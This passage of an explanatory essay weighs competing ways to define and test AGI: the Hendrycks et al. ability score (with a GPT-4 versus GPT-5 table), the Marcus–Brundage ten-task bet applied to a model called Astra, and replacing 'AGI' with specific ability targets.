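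Memory also matters more to this side than the comparison with amnesia suggests. A person with severe amnesia may be highly intelligent, but could not do most jobs or learn a trade. The Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories inside the model or in a file of notes, as long as it learns from people and adapts to them. That is reasonable, but Astra's 62.7% came from a harness that made it rely on its own notes.

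People with different definitions of AGI could disagree forever about the same machine, so their disagreement does not show that AGI has yet to arrive. Huxiu claims that it does, because people would stop arguing if a system had really crossed the threshold.

The supporters make a good case for calling today's best models "general", but they have not shown that Astra matches people across the full range of thinking tasks or that it meets the charter's definition. The dispute is therefore partly about wording, and more testing won't resolve that part. People also disagree about facts, such as whether Astra could run a business for a year, and a trial could settle those questions.

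### Turning the definition into a score

One remedy is to define AGI in enough detail that people can calculate a score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on many mental tests vary together, and divides each into narrower ones. Long-term memory storage, for example, includes retelling a story after a delay and continuing to follow a user's corrections.

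Testers give the model tasks adapted from those that psychologists use on people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability, out of 10 | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
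| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics, reasoning and hearing accounted for 19 of those points, and storing memories accounted for none. Developers can see from the separate scores, but not from the total, which abilities still need work.

Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt both helped write the paper, a few months after they had disagreed sharply about how soon AI would make advances in mathematics. People with opposite expectations can evidently agree on what AGI is.

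Equal weights are a matter of choice, and they affect how close a system seems to be. Someone who thinks hearing and speed are irrelevant could leave them out, which would raise GPT-5's score to:

(57 − 6 − 3) / 80 = 60%

The weights do not affect whether a system counts as AGI, because a score of 100 requires full marks in every ability. They do affect lower scores, and someone might also say that a zero for storing memories makes any total meaningless. The definition is therefore better for deciding whether a system is AGI than for measuring how close it is.

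The definition, however, leaves out much of what people care about. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills and say that their score does not directly predict automation, so a system with 100 points might still be unable to do most jobs. The scoring also has some odd results, such as a well-educated deaf adult losing most of the points for hearing. Testers still have to decide whether to score a model alone or with the software around it, since a model that saves notes to a file might get points for memory that it would not get alone.

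### Fixing the tasks in advance

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, instead bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks and, according to the AGI Society, regarded success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. The evidence so far is patchy, and some of it is about models other than Astra.

| Task | Evidence by late 2026 |
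|---|---|
| Learn a new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Astra solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games with its memory features, but these are small and simple |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Astra helped do this for the Navier–Stokes proof, but the task covers any proof |
| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | A legal software company praised Astra in OpenAI's announcement, but Astra still makes things up |
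| Write short biographies without inventing facts | The same weakness applies |
| Write over 10,000 lines of reliable code for a non-expert | Astra scored 57.9% on a test of difficult software tasks |
| Understand a new novel | Astra did worse than Sol at reasoning over long documents |
| Understand a new film | None of the results above test this |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery | The Navier–Stokes proof is the nearest candidate, but it came from OpenAI's internal model |
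| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | None of the results above test this |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | None of the results above test this |

Nobody could fairly conclude from this that Astra has passed eight tasks. A supporter might reach eight by judging generously and combining the results of several systems, but then no single system would have shown the generality the tasks are supposed to measure.

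Because Marcus and Brundage fixed the list before they knew the results, neither can quietly change the standard. The list also covers very different kinds of work, so a narrow system should do badly. But it uses phrases such as "Pulitzer-calibre", and judges could disagree about whether a novel is that good.

The standard is also very high. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and the scoring supports this. Three of the ten tasks call for work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. A system that failed all three could pass at most seven, so any system that passes eight must do something that hardly any people have done. Most well-educated adults would fail. Passing would therefore be excellent evidence of AGI, but failing is weak evidence against it. Marcus made a stronger objection when he said that Huang had given "no evidence and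 no definitions".

### Giving up the word

The remaining remedy is to name particular abilities instead of asking about AGI. Altman and Pachocki have said they want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and will define what that means at the time instead of trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI." The Decoder objects that this lets Altman choose whatever goal he likes. The objection is fair as long as OpenAI postpones the definition, because a company that sets its standard after seeing the result can hardly fail to meet it.

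A claim about a specific ability can be precise enough that people who disagree about AGI could still agree on whether it came true. For example, a laboratory could promise that by March 2028 its system will take a research question and write a paper without human help, spending no more than $10,000 on computing. To meet the promise, at least half of the system's papers would have to be ranked above the average paper at a leading conference by reviewers who do not know which papers came from the system.

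The drawback is that nobody would be measuring generality, which is why people cared about AGI in the first place. A system could meet the research target and be useless at caring for a patient or running a shop. One could add more abilities to the list, but someone would have to decide when it was long enough, which reopens the argument about the definition. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, made a related point about the charter to Information Age. She said that deciding which work counts as economically valuable is partly a value judgement, and that it leaves out things such as care and ethical judgement. Choosing which abilities to list involves the same kind of judgement.

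Some organizations can replace the term AGI with a list of specific abilities more easily than others. A hospital that wants a system to read scans loses nothing by doing so, but a government worried about a machine that could take over almost any kind of work loses a good deal, because no short list of abilities describes that danger. OpenAI would also have to rewrite its charter's promise to help a rival that comes close to building AGI.

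Any of these remedies would have improved the debate in September. If Huang had written that Astra would score 100 under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, even people who disliked that definition could have started testing his claim the same day.
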